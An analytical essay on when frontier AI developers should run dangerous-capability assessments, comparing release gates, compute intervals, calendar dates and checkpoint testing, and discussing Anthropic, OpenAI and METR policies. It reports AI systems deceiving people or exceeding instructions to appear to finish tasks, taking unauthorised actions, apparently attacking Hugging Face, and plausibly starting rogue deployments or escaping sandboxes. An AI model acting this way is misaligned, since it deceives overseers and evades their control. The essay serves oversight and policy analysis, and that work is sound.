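Requiring tests before each release seems harder to game than requiring them at compute intervals if "release" is defined broadly, because outsiders can dispute how a developer labels a model but cannot check the unpublished trend line behind a compute estimate. If the definition is narrow, the release rule may well be easier to game, because renaming a model takes less effort than manipulating an estimate.

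### Five releases in 111 days

The main drawback of testing before each release is how often it requires a full assessment. Anthropic released models on 9 June, 24 July, and 1, 22 and 28 September 2026, an average of about 28 days apart. At that pace, the company would have to complete about 13 full assessments a year. Testing at each fourfold increase in effective compute would require 1.6 a year if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and 3.2 if it grows 81-fold.

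In the earlier worked example, the cheapest fixed schedule cost the equivalent of 6.9 full assessments a year, including the damage from late detection. Thirteen assessments a year would cost almost twice as much before counting any damage. A large developer could probably afford this. Even if every assessment included a $1.9 million biology trial, the trials would cost about $25 million a year.

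Time and staff are scarcer. The sessions of that biology trial lasted 57 days, twice the average gap between Anthropic's releases. The 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice come to four weeks, about as long as that gap, so outside evaluators would finish one model just as the next was due. If each of the September releases had required a 30-day assessment, three assessments would have been under way at once at the end of August, all needing the same few specialists.

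Testing time already seems to be shrinking. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, instead of the months they once had. One former tester of GPT-4 said that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient, and Heidecke said that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In July 2026 outside testers told Axios about similar cuts.

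Both accounts could be true. Automated tests do save time, and OpenAI says in its framework that it needs evaluations suited to faster deployment, because advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before. But a release gate also makes the problem worse, because the product team sets the assessment's deadline. If training finishes late and the launch date doesn't move, the testers lose time. A compute interval doesn't tie the assessment to a launch, although a developer can rush that assessment too.

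Developers can save time by testing a late checkpoint while training continues, then releasing the finished model. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this and considered the checkpoints basically identical to the final models. That may be correct when little training remains, but the tested and released models still differ, and someone has to show that the difference is small.

OpenAI does not carry out a full assessment before every release. Its 2025 framework requires automated evaluations for every covered model. More demanding work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, follows if the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence. If the automated scores stay below preset levels, the group can conclude that the model has not crossed a threshold and recommend nothing further. This makes frequent releases manageable, but a model can reach the public without ever having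 had a full assessment.

A developer could also save work by reusing a stronger model's results for a weaker one. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Sonnet 5.5, from its cheaper line, six days later. If Opus 5.5 had just passed a full assessment, Sonnet 5.5 would probably need only a short check that it was no stronger in any dangerous domain. Reusing results this way might cut the 13 assessments a year to a handful.

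### Long gaps and slipping dates

When releases are frequent, testing before each one tracks progress closely. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, releases are 28 days apart and assessments take a month, effective compute would grow about 1.4-fold between the start of one assessment and the next decision, compared with 4.8-fold under a fourfold compute interval. But a rule based only on releases sets no maximum time between assessments. If the same developer released nothing for a year, growth before the next decision would reach almost 11-fold, and any use inside the company would go unassessed in the meantime.

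Under a pure release gate, nobody has to retest a released model until the developer changes it or the way people can use it. The model may stay available for a year or more while users develop better tools and prompts for it. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people might later get from a model.

A launch plan gives company staff a date for which they can reserve experts. Outsiders typically learn the date on the day, and they cannot predict it well from the average gap between releases. An evaluator who had expected Anthropic's next model 28 days after 22 September would have been more than three weeks late. Testing before each release therefore gives outsiders no more advance notice than a compute interval does, although they can at least check afterwards that a report exists.

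Launch dates also change, which matters if other safety work depends on them. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. If that launch then slips, as GPT-6.1 Astra's did, the old model stays in use with an old report, and outsiders may not know that a new one was due.

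## Risks from models used before release

METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while the company that built it is still its only user. The case for testing before each release assumes that a dangerous model does little harm until users can reach it. METR compares release testing to crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because those products mainly endanger the people who buy them. It thinks powerful AI is better compared to research on dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, where strict security starts long before anyone uses the results.

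### Theft, misuse by staff and autonomous action

Anyone who steals a model's weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards. This risk starts as soon as the weights exist, even if nobody is using the model. A company can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and stop staff by switching off internal access, but neither step protects weights that a thief can still reach. METR concludes that training a model is much harder to reverse than deploying it.

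Employees could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR adds that the public probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use a very powerful system. If a company tests a model only after its staff have started using it, the test comes too late to prevent any earlier misuse.

METR's remaining concern is that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little supervision, might pursue goals that nobody intended. Inside a company, it could sabotage research, copy its weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. METR thinks some of this could happen even during training.

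METR still wants developers to test models before release, though it considers such tests probably necessary but insufficient on their own. At a minimum, it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also asks them to forecast what their next models will be able to do, and not to build models that their safeguards cannot handle.

### How much a release adds

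A release still multiplies the number of people who could misuse a model. Suppose 1,000 employees can use a model without safeguards, and 100 million customers can use it with safeguards that stop 99.9% of misuse. If employees and customers are equally likely to attempt misuse, there will still be 100 times as many successful attempts by customers as by employees. METR concedes in a footnote that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by outside users and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons.

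Anthropic used similar reasoning in May 2025, when it decided that its security standard for models that could help amateurs make weapons need not cover sophisticated insiders. It explained that the danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than through theft. In its view, the few employees who might be able to steal a model added little to the risk.

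This reply is strong for misuse by employees, at least when the harm depends on how many people try. It is weaker for theft, because a thief who published the weights would create as many potential misusers as an open release, with no safeguards. Anthropic's current policy accounts for this risk by recommending that developers show that neither use of their products nor theft of their weights makes a chemical or biological catastrophe significantly more likely.

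The reply doesn't address autonomous action, because that risk doesn't depend on the number of users. In the same May 2025 entry, Anthropic treated automated AI research differently from weapons. It wrote that the danger from automated research generally came from AI systems that sabotage the company from within.

| Risk | When it can start | What a release adds |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | At release | Nearly all of the risk |
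| Theft of weights | When the weights first exist | Little, unless the company publishes the weights |
| Misuse by staff | At first internal use | Little |
| Autonomous action by the model | During training or testing | More copies in more places, often with less supervision |

A release gate is therefore a reasonable main defence against customers who want help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The other risks in the table require earlier assessment. Even a test before internal use may come too late to protect against theft, because the weights of a partly trained model can already be worth stealing.

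### Two incidents in 2026

METR based its 2025 argument mostly on what models might do. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had had two incidents involving models it had not released.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw it take unauthorised actions. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then let a limited group use it again. That group had been using the model for several weeks when OpenAI published the post, so anyone outside the company who relied on the post learned of the pause only after it had ended.

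A release gate would not have applied, since OpenAI was not releasing the model. A gate at internal deployment would have come at the right moment but might well not have caught the problem. OpenAI reports that its existing evaluations had not captured these failures, so running the same tests earlier would not have revealed them. Staff found the problem because they were watching a small deployment they could stop. This weakens the case for METR's recommendation as well as for release gates, although METR also asks for better internal monitoring. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that developers should combine tests with limited use, close monitoring and the ability to pause.

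The other incident was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates to 11–13 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers. The agents were being tested at the time, so a release gate would not have applied either. A rule about internal deployment probably would not have covered them, because companies usually treat testing as a step before deployment.

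The attack also complicates the choice of a schedule, because full assessments include tests without the usual safeguards, and more frequent assessments create more opportunities for an accident of this kind. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Once a model is capable enough, its developer needs to check that the test environment can contain it before starting the full assessment.

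### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Both incidents became public through the company involved. METR tried to study the same risks from outside in its Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026 and was published on 19 May. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts about the project, adds that METR could read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. METR prepared a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose.

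METR mainly asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

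METR based this on evidence that the agents' abilities were uneven. When progress was easy to check, they finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse at tasks that required strategic judgement or stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

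These findings only partly support METR's 2025 argument. They show that a model can plausibly act without permission before release, but also suggest that the damage would have been limited in early 2026. METR warned, however, that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible within months.

METR also argues that assessing a whole company periodically is a much more promising way to study misalignment (the pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend) than assessing one model when it is released. One good reason, given in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), is that the danger depends partly on the company's security, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. Giving agents wider permissions raises the risk even if the model stays the same. A major change in permissions or monitoring should therefore trigger reassessment under an internal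 schedule, much as new tools and wider access do under a good release rule.

In May, 80,000 Hours reported that METR planned to repeat the exercise later in 2026 with any company willing to take part. This is a weak schedule because a company with something to hide can decline.

### Starting the clock at internal use

80,000 Hours is wrong about California when it claims that existing laws cover models only once companies start selling them to the public. The state's SB 53 requires large developers to address internal use in their published frameworks. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the framework must describe the company's risk assessments and safeguards before extensive internal use of a model, and explain why the company considers them adequate. It must also address the risk that a model gets around internal oversight. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly,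 the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

Testing models before internal deployment would answer METR's objection most directly, and OpenAI's November 2026 policy also requires a safety review at that point. But it is hard to define when internal deployment begins. METR refers to "widespread" internal use and SB 53 covers "extensive" use, so neither would clearly have covered OpenAI's long-horizon model, which only a limited group was using. A rule that applied when the first employee outside the training and testing teams got access would be stricter and easier to enforce, but requiring a full assessment then would prevent the small, monitored deployment in which OpenAI found its problem. It seems better to require a short test before limited use, and a full assessment before the company gives most of its staff access or lets the model run for long periods without supervision.

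The number of assessments would probably be manageable. METR's autumn study of Anthropic included three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If these were the only major internal models, Anthropic would have needed a full assessment every month or two, no more often than if it assessed every release. Each model might then need only a short check at its later launch.

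Delay is the larger drawback, because staff cannot fully use a new model while assessors work on it. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Self-reported gains like this are unreliable. Still, staff who believe them will be reluctant to wait four weeks, and a company under that pressure may be tempted to call early use "testing". Outsiders would be unlikely to notice, since they may not know the model exists.

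SB 53 partly addresses this with a reporting rule. As Mayer Brown (2025) describes it, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The state therefore knows when to expect the next summary, even if it knows nothing about the company's models. But the rule sets a schedule for reports and does not clearly require a new assessment for each one. A model first used internally just after one summary could also go unmentioned for three months, or longer if the developer has set a longer interval.

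### Who decides what is significant

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that an internally deployed model could pose risks that "significantly exceed" those of all models it has publicly analysed. This comparison is a strength because small improvements count together towards the threshold, as they did under the company's old compute rule.

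Anthropic's internal trigger covers only two kinds of risk, automated research and misalignment in high-stakes settings. It omits chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic includes in the equivalent rule for public releases. This fits the argument that weapons risks come mainly from large numbers of users, but it doesn't account for the theft of model weights. If an internal model became much better at helping someone make a biological weapon, the rule would not require an analysis, even if the weights were attractive to thieves.

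The bigger problem is that the policy does not define "significantly". The old rule set a number, but now the company decides both how large the increase in risk is and how large an increase counts as significant. The policy sets one concrete minimum for its regular risk reports, which must cover any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But the 30-day rule does not repeat this minimum, and METR found in the autumn that human researchers still controlled Anthropic's research process.

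The 30 days also start when the company makes its determination, rather than when the model is first used. Suppose Anthropic deployed a model internally on 1 March and concluded on 1 June that it was significantly riskier. The analysis would be due on 1 July, four months after deployment. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate was equivalent to ninefold growth in effective compute a year, the new one is equivalent to about 65-fold growth (9^1.9). That is a fourfold increase over four months, a full interval under the old rule. Most of this growth would occur before the determination, and the 30 days after it would account for only a factor of 1.4.

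In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But they disagree about whether those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which METR thinks is plausible. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

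Even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute. Anthropic's policy counts AI research as dramatically accelerated if progress has doubled, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress. METR's estimate of 1.9 is just short of double, and its confidence interval extends well to either side. Ajeya Cotra of METR nonetheless wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, in a comment Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic admits in the policy's changelog that this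 threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". But a number still gives outsiders something specific to dispute, unlike the word "significantly".

Another solution is to let an outside evaluator make the judgement. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the previous month, recommends that such teams assess internal use continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A team with this access could see a new model enter use without waiting for the company to announce it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy does not let any outside evaluator start the 30-day clock. If Anthropic gave the team that power, the lack of a definition for "significantly" would matter less.

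The public would still have to take much of the evaluators' judgement on trust. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

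## Reassessing on fixed calendar dates

Under a calendar schedule, full assessments are due on fixed dates, such as the first day of each quarter. This avoids the main problem with Anthropic's 30-day rule, because nobody has to decide that a model's risks are "significantly" greater before an assessment falls due. It also removes the need to estimate effective compute or define a release. However, the schedule doesn't adjust to how fast models are improving, so they can improve much more between some assessments than others.

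Some calendar rules set dates for testing, and others only for reporting. Suppose a developer tests a model in January, gives it new tools in March and publishes a report in June. Under a reporting rule, the developer has complied, even though it hasn't tested the model with the new tools. A testing rule would have required new results. California's SB 53, which requires summaries on internal use every three months, is mainly a reporting rule.

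### From three months to six

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a full assessment every three months, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold. The company extended the interval to six months in October 2024, partly because it had finished one round three days late. It also explained in the policy's changelog that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

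The earlier cost formula can show when such a change pays off. In the worked example, testing every three months costs the equivalent of 7 full assessments a year, including the damage from late detection, and testing every six months costs 8. This assumes that both kinds of assessment always find a crossing. If each rushed assessment misses a crossing with probability *b*, and the misses are independent, the crossing goes undetected for an extra *b*/(1 − *b*) intervals on average. The yearly cost of testing every three months is then

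4 + 6 × (1/2 + *b*/(1 − *b*))

This equals 8 when *b* is one in seven. If rushed assessments miss more than that and careful ones miss nothing, the six-month interval is better. Anthropic had admitted gaps in elicitation, so a miss rate of one in seven is plausible. But the longer interval helps only if staff use the extra time to improve the tests.

Critics objected that the new wording did not firmly commit Anthropic to a six-month limit. The policy referred to six months' worth of accumulated improvements, so a company could argue that a slow half-year had produced only four months' worth. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time, which rules out this reading. A plain sentence requiring an assessment every six months would have avoided the dispute.

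### From tests to reports

Anthropic replaced this testing rule with a reporting rule in February 2026. Under Version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models as of a "coverage date", along with any internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At release, a new model gets a system card rather than its own Risk Report. The card describes the model's abilities and safety, and Anthropic holds it to a lower standard of thoroughness.

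A Risk Report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy does not say how recent those results must be. In principle, Anthropic could publish a report on time using results from tests it ran for a system card several months earlier.

The coverage date can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in July 2026 so that staff would not have to rush very recent changes into a long document. The allowance is sensible, but it means that the public's information can be seven months old when the next report appears.

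So far, Anthropic has used nearly all the time its policy allows. It announced the new policy on 24 February 2026 and linked to the first Risk Report in the same post. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) dates the second report to 14 August, ten days short of six months later. METR's review of the second report refers to the models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication, so that was apparently the coverage date. The next report is due by 14 February 2027. A model that entered use on 16 July 2026 could therefore wait about seven months for its first Risk Report, unless it was capable or risky enough to need a separate analysis.

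Version 3.4 still appeared to be in force in mid-November. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article of 12 November, Zinner (2026) found nothing on Anthropic's policy page more recent than the August report. However, the company might update the policy to keep humans in control of frontier model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which draws on TechCrunch.

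### How much progress fits between two dates

Other calendar rules use shorter and longer intervals. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its AI systems every three months. The European Union's code of practice calls for updates every six months on a developer's most capable models. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

METR's time horizon gives a rough idea of how much models could improve between assessments at each interval. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow between two assessments at three different rates.

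| Time horizon doubles every | Growth in three months | In six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 89 days | 2.0-fold | 4.1-fold | 17-fold |

If a model could handle ten-hour tasks at one assessment, its successor six months later would handle tasks of about 18 hours at the slowest rate and 41 hours at the fastest.

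All three rates have limits. The seven-month figure is METR's long-run trend for 2019 to 2025, which includes years when progress was slower than it is now. The four-month figure is close to the 4.2 months that the UK's AI Security Institute published in May 2026, but the institute used a stricter version of the measure, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Anthropic also put the doubling time at roughly four months. The 89-day figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and covers only models released since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the true doubling time was probably somewhat longer.

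METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a level that the strongest models reached in spring 2026, so the time horizon can't show whether the fastest trend has continued. The time horizon also doesn't measure dangerous capabilities directly, so a model with a time horizon four times as long isn't necessarily four times as useful to someone building a weapon.

The result is similar when progress is measured in effective compute. If Anthropic's progress was equivalent to ninefold annual growth in effective compute before October 2025 and about 65-fold annual growth afterwards, the increase over a six-month interval rose from threefold to about eightfold. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. A schedule based on raw training compute would therefore have missed it too. Anthropic's old rule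 might have caught it, because the company measured effective compute by results.

Naver's framework calls for an earlier evaluation if performance increases sixfold within the three months. But if performance means effective compute, it would have to grow more than 1,296-fold a year (6 × 6 × 6 × 6) to trigger a test before the scheduled date, so the date would almost always determine when Naver tests. This matters little, because even 65-fold annual growth amounts to less than threefold growth in three months.

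A year is too long to wait between tests, because at ninefold growth a year, a developer would need a ninefold buffer even if the assessment took no time. A year may be reasonable for an audit, though, if the auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own procedures, which change more slowly than its models. Anthropic already plans to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it kept its procedural commitments, but not whether its conclusions about risk were correct.

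### A threshold met between two reports

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research, and its next Risk Report may still have been three months away.

The August report had put the acceleration at less than the required factor of two. Zinner recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

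Anthropic then revised its account in a series of filings for its stock-market listing. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, 88 days after the August report, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

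The reporting schedule alone would have let Anthropic wait until February to say so. The 30-day rule might not have required earlier disclosure either, because it applies to individual models in internal use, and this conclusion was about future models and the general pace of research. The release of Claude Mythos 5.2 had not settled the matter. Its system card, dated one day before the filing, said that the model had not met the threshold but that this assessment was uncertain. Investors and the public learned of the conclusion from a prospectus, probably because companies selling shares must keep their risk disclosures up to date.

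A shorter reporting interval would not fully solve this. Faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is done, and a developer needs several models to distinguish a new trend from one unusually good result. Anthropic's threshold allows for this delay by counting a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed. That can bring the warning forward, but outsiders can't easily check the company's expectations. Zinner points out that Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

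### Whether dates ignore risk

An industry submission in the German lobby register objects that fixed dates are not risk-based and divert safety staff from other work. No schedule with equal intervals is risk-based, because a developer has to spend as much effort on a model far below every threshold as on one about to cross one. Anthropic's experience with its three-month limit supports the objection about staff, since the people who had to run the next round of tests could otherwise have improved the tests.

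Good evidence can also take longer to gather than a fixed schedule allows. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. Passing them did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials had not settled the question, partly because they took so long. A team with a deadline in three months may therefore have to choose between a test that is no longer very informative and one it can't finish in time.

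The best reply is that a fixed date triggers a reassessment even when nobody has noticed a change. Anthropic reported on 2 November that it had failed to recognise one such change, an acceleration, while it was happening.

Risk can also rise without any change in the model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August. Over 11 months, the company had not applied its bioweapon classifiers, which are meant to block dangerous requests, to 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models. A release rule, a compute interval or a capability test would probably not have triggered a reassessment, because the problem was in the safeguards. But the policy requires each Risk Report to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous one, so staff have to check for them.

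This only partly supports fixed dates. Anthropic may have found the lapse for reasons unrelated to the report. It also had to downgrade its February verdict because of the lapse, so a scheduled review had already failed to account for it. A fixed date guarantees another review, but that review may also fail.

A developer can answer much of the industry objection by spacing the dates unequally. After each assessment, it would set the next date according to how far the model is below the threshold. If the model is a factor of *m* below it, effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and an assessment takes *D* months, the next one has to start within

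12 × ln *m* / ln *g* − *D* months

With a one-month assessment and ninefold annual growth, this gives intervals of 8.8 months for a model sixfold below the threshold and 5 months for one threefold below. At 65-fold growth, the intervals shrink to about 4.2 and 2.2 months. Staff would then spend most of their time on the domains where a model is most likely to cross the threshold, and everyone would still know the next date in advance.

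The weakness of this kind of schedule is that it requires an estimate of *m*, and Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024 because it could not make such estimates with confidence. An overestimate would delay the next assessment, so the schedule also needs a fixed maximum interval. Six months would be reasonable at ninefold growth, but too long at the faster rate for a model threefold below the threshold.

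### The cost of assessing by date

A developer that reassesses every six months carries out two rounds a year, compared with the 13 that Anthropic would have needed at its summer pace of releases. It can also save work within each round by analysing similar models together, as Anthropic expects to do in its Risk Reports, so five releases in one period need not mean five separate analyses. Each round still takes substantial work. The August report ran to 186 pages and covered both released and unreleased models.

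The cost of reassessing on fixed dates does not fall when progress slows, and it is nearly as high for a small developer with weak models as for a large one. Exempting models that are clearly weaker than ones already assessed would solve most of this problem.

Fixed dates also keep assessments going when releases stop. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. If only a release triggered an assessment, no new assessment of those models would be due until the pause ended, even if employees used them every day. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by 14 February whether or not the pause has ended.

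The August report disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Employees were already heavily using the stronger one, Model 2, to write software and automate engineering work.

### Launching after the date and writing thin reports

A developer can exploit a calendar rule by launching a model just after the coverage date, which leaves the longest possible time before the next report. It can do this without misstating anything, and outsiders can rarely tell whether the timing was deliberate. Anthropic has more freedom because it can publish any time between three and six months after the last report. It could publish early to avoid covering a new model, or delay until a weak result had improved.

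Version 3.4 limits this in two ways. A public model that is significantly more capable than those already analysed needs its own analysis at launch. If Anthropic starts using a risky internal model between reports, it has to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This explanation comes too late to prevent harm, but having to give it makes a badly timed deployment more embarrassing for the company.

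It is harder to stop a company from meeting the date with a weak report. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic had published on time, so a regulator who checked only the date would have found nothing wrong.

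The review did have an effect. When METR (2026) published it on 8 May, along with an updated version, it expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly. The review came out 73 days after the report, and METR's review of the August report took 83 days. If Anthropic published every three months, readers would get an outside opinion on one report only a week or two before the next.

The policy requires an external review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request one. Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers the Risk Reports valuable for transparency but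 notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Even honest and careful staff can produce a thin report if the tests no longer work, and running those tests more often would not help. ai.rud.is notes that models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based evaluations for automated research by August, and that the company expressed its conclusion on that risk with noticeably less conviction than before.

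### Notice for outsiders

Fixed dates are easier for outsiders to predict than compute intervals or releases. A regulator can hire staff for a known month, and an outside evaluator can reserve specialists without seeing the developer's training plans. Anyone without access to the developer's data can also tell when a report is late.

Anthropic's range of three to six months gives up part of this advantage. After the August report, an evaluator knew only that the next one would arrive between 14 November and 14 February, and three months is a long time to keep a biological weapons specialist available. A single date would be more useful to outsiders and would leave the company less room to choose a convenient moment.

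However, if evaluators can plan around a date, the developer can time its launches around it too. One compromise would be to fix the publication date and let an outside body choose a coverage date in the month before publication, announcing it only on the day. Evaluators could still reserve their time, but the developer could not be sure that a model launched that month would escape the report.

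## Running automated evaluations on training checkpoints

Compute intervals, release gates and fixed dates usually leave weeks or months between assessments, because each one triggers a full assessment that takes about a month. Automated evaluations let a developer test far more often and start while the model is still in training. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during AI development. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its Critical level, which the company can provide only if it learns before training ends that the model has reached that level.

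*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing models for extreme risks at regular intervals during training. Before a large training run, a developer would also test its earlier models and some smaller experimental ones to forecast how the new model will do. If the results during the run were worrying enough, the developer would pause the run and investigate the cause, then change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues add that a change of method should fix the underlying problem, not merely lower the evaluation score. They also advise developers to plan for interruptions by not promising firm launch dates and by having other work ready for the idle computers.

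### From a saved copy to a stopped run

Developers already save checkpoints so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. Staff have to make a checkpoint usable before they can test it. A model in pretraining has learned only to continue text, so it may respond to an exam question by writing more exam questions. A short round of instruction training on example requests and good responses usually fixes this. Staff should use the same examples and settings each time, because otherwise a change in scores might come from the instruction training rather than the model. Later checkpoints, from reinforcement learning, can already follow instructions but may refuse dangerous requests, so staff may need a version without refusal training.

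The checkpoint then attempts a fixed set of tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. Isolation matters more for a checkpoint than for a finished model because the checkpoint may not have completed its safety training. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got limited internet access through a network misconfiguration, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site ITHome. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, announced in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems. Each checkpoint test is another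 opportunity for an escape, so a developer should check the sandbox again as the model improves.

Software grades the answers and compares the scores with those of earlier checkpoints. If a score passes a preset line, an alert goes to someone with the authority to stop the run. OpenAI has described such a system for dangerous behaviour, though not for capability scores. Its monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company said in August. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. ITHome reports that a central control can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order.

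Half an hour is too short to investigate a surprising score on a biology test, since even repeating the test may take hours. But training should still stop by default if nobody has explained a capability alert by the time the next checkpoint is due.

### Which tests can run without people

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to automate because they have an answer key. Programming exercises work nearly as well, since software can run and test the code. In security exercises, the model usually has to find a hidden string of text that it can reach only by breaking into a practice system. Longer agent tasks are also suitable if their output can be checked, such as a working program or a reproduced research result. A second model can grade free-form answers, but its mistakes affect the score.

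Trials with human novices are too slow to run at every checkpoint. The biology trial described earlier took 57 days of laboratory sessions, so the checkpoint being studied would have been two months old by the end. Expert red-teaming is also too slow, because experts have to explore the model and change their approach as they learn, but they can still test a few checkpoints. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* includes OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4o, in which more than 100 outside red-teamers had several months of access before launch to versions from various stages of training.

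OpenAI similarly divides its testing between automated evaluations and expert-led "deep dives" (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Automated evaluations can show that a model has improved at related tasks, but someone still has to decide whether a person could use that improvement to cause harm.

### What developers report doing

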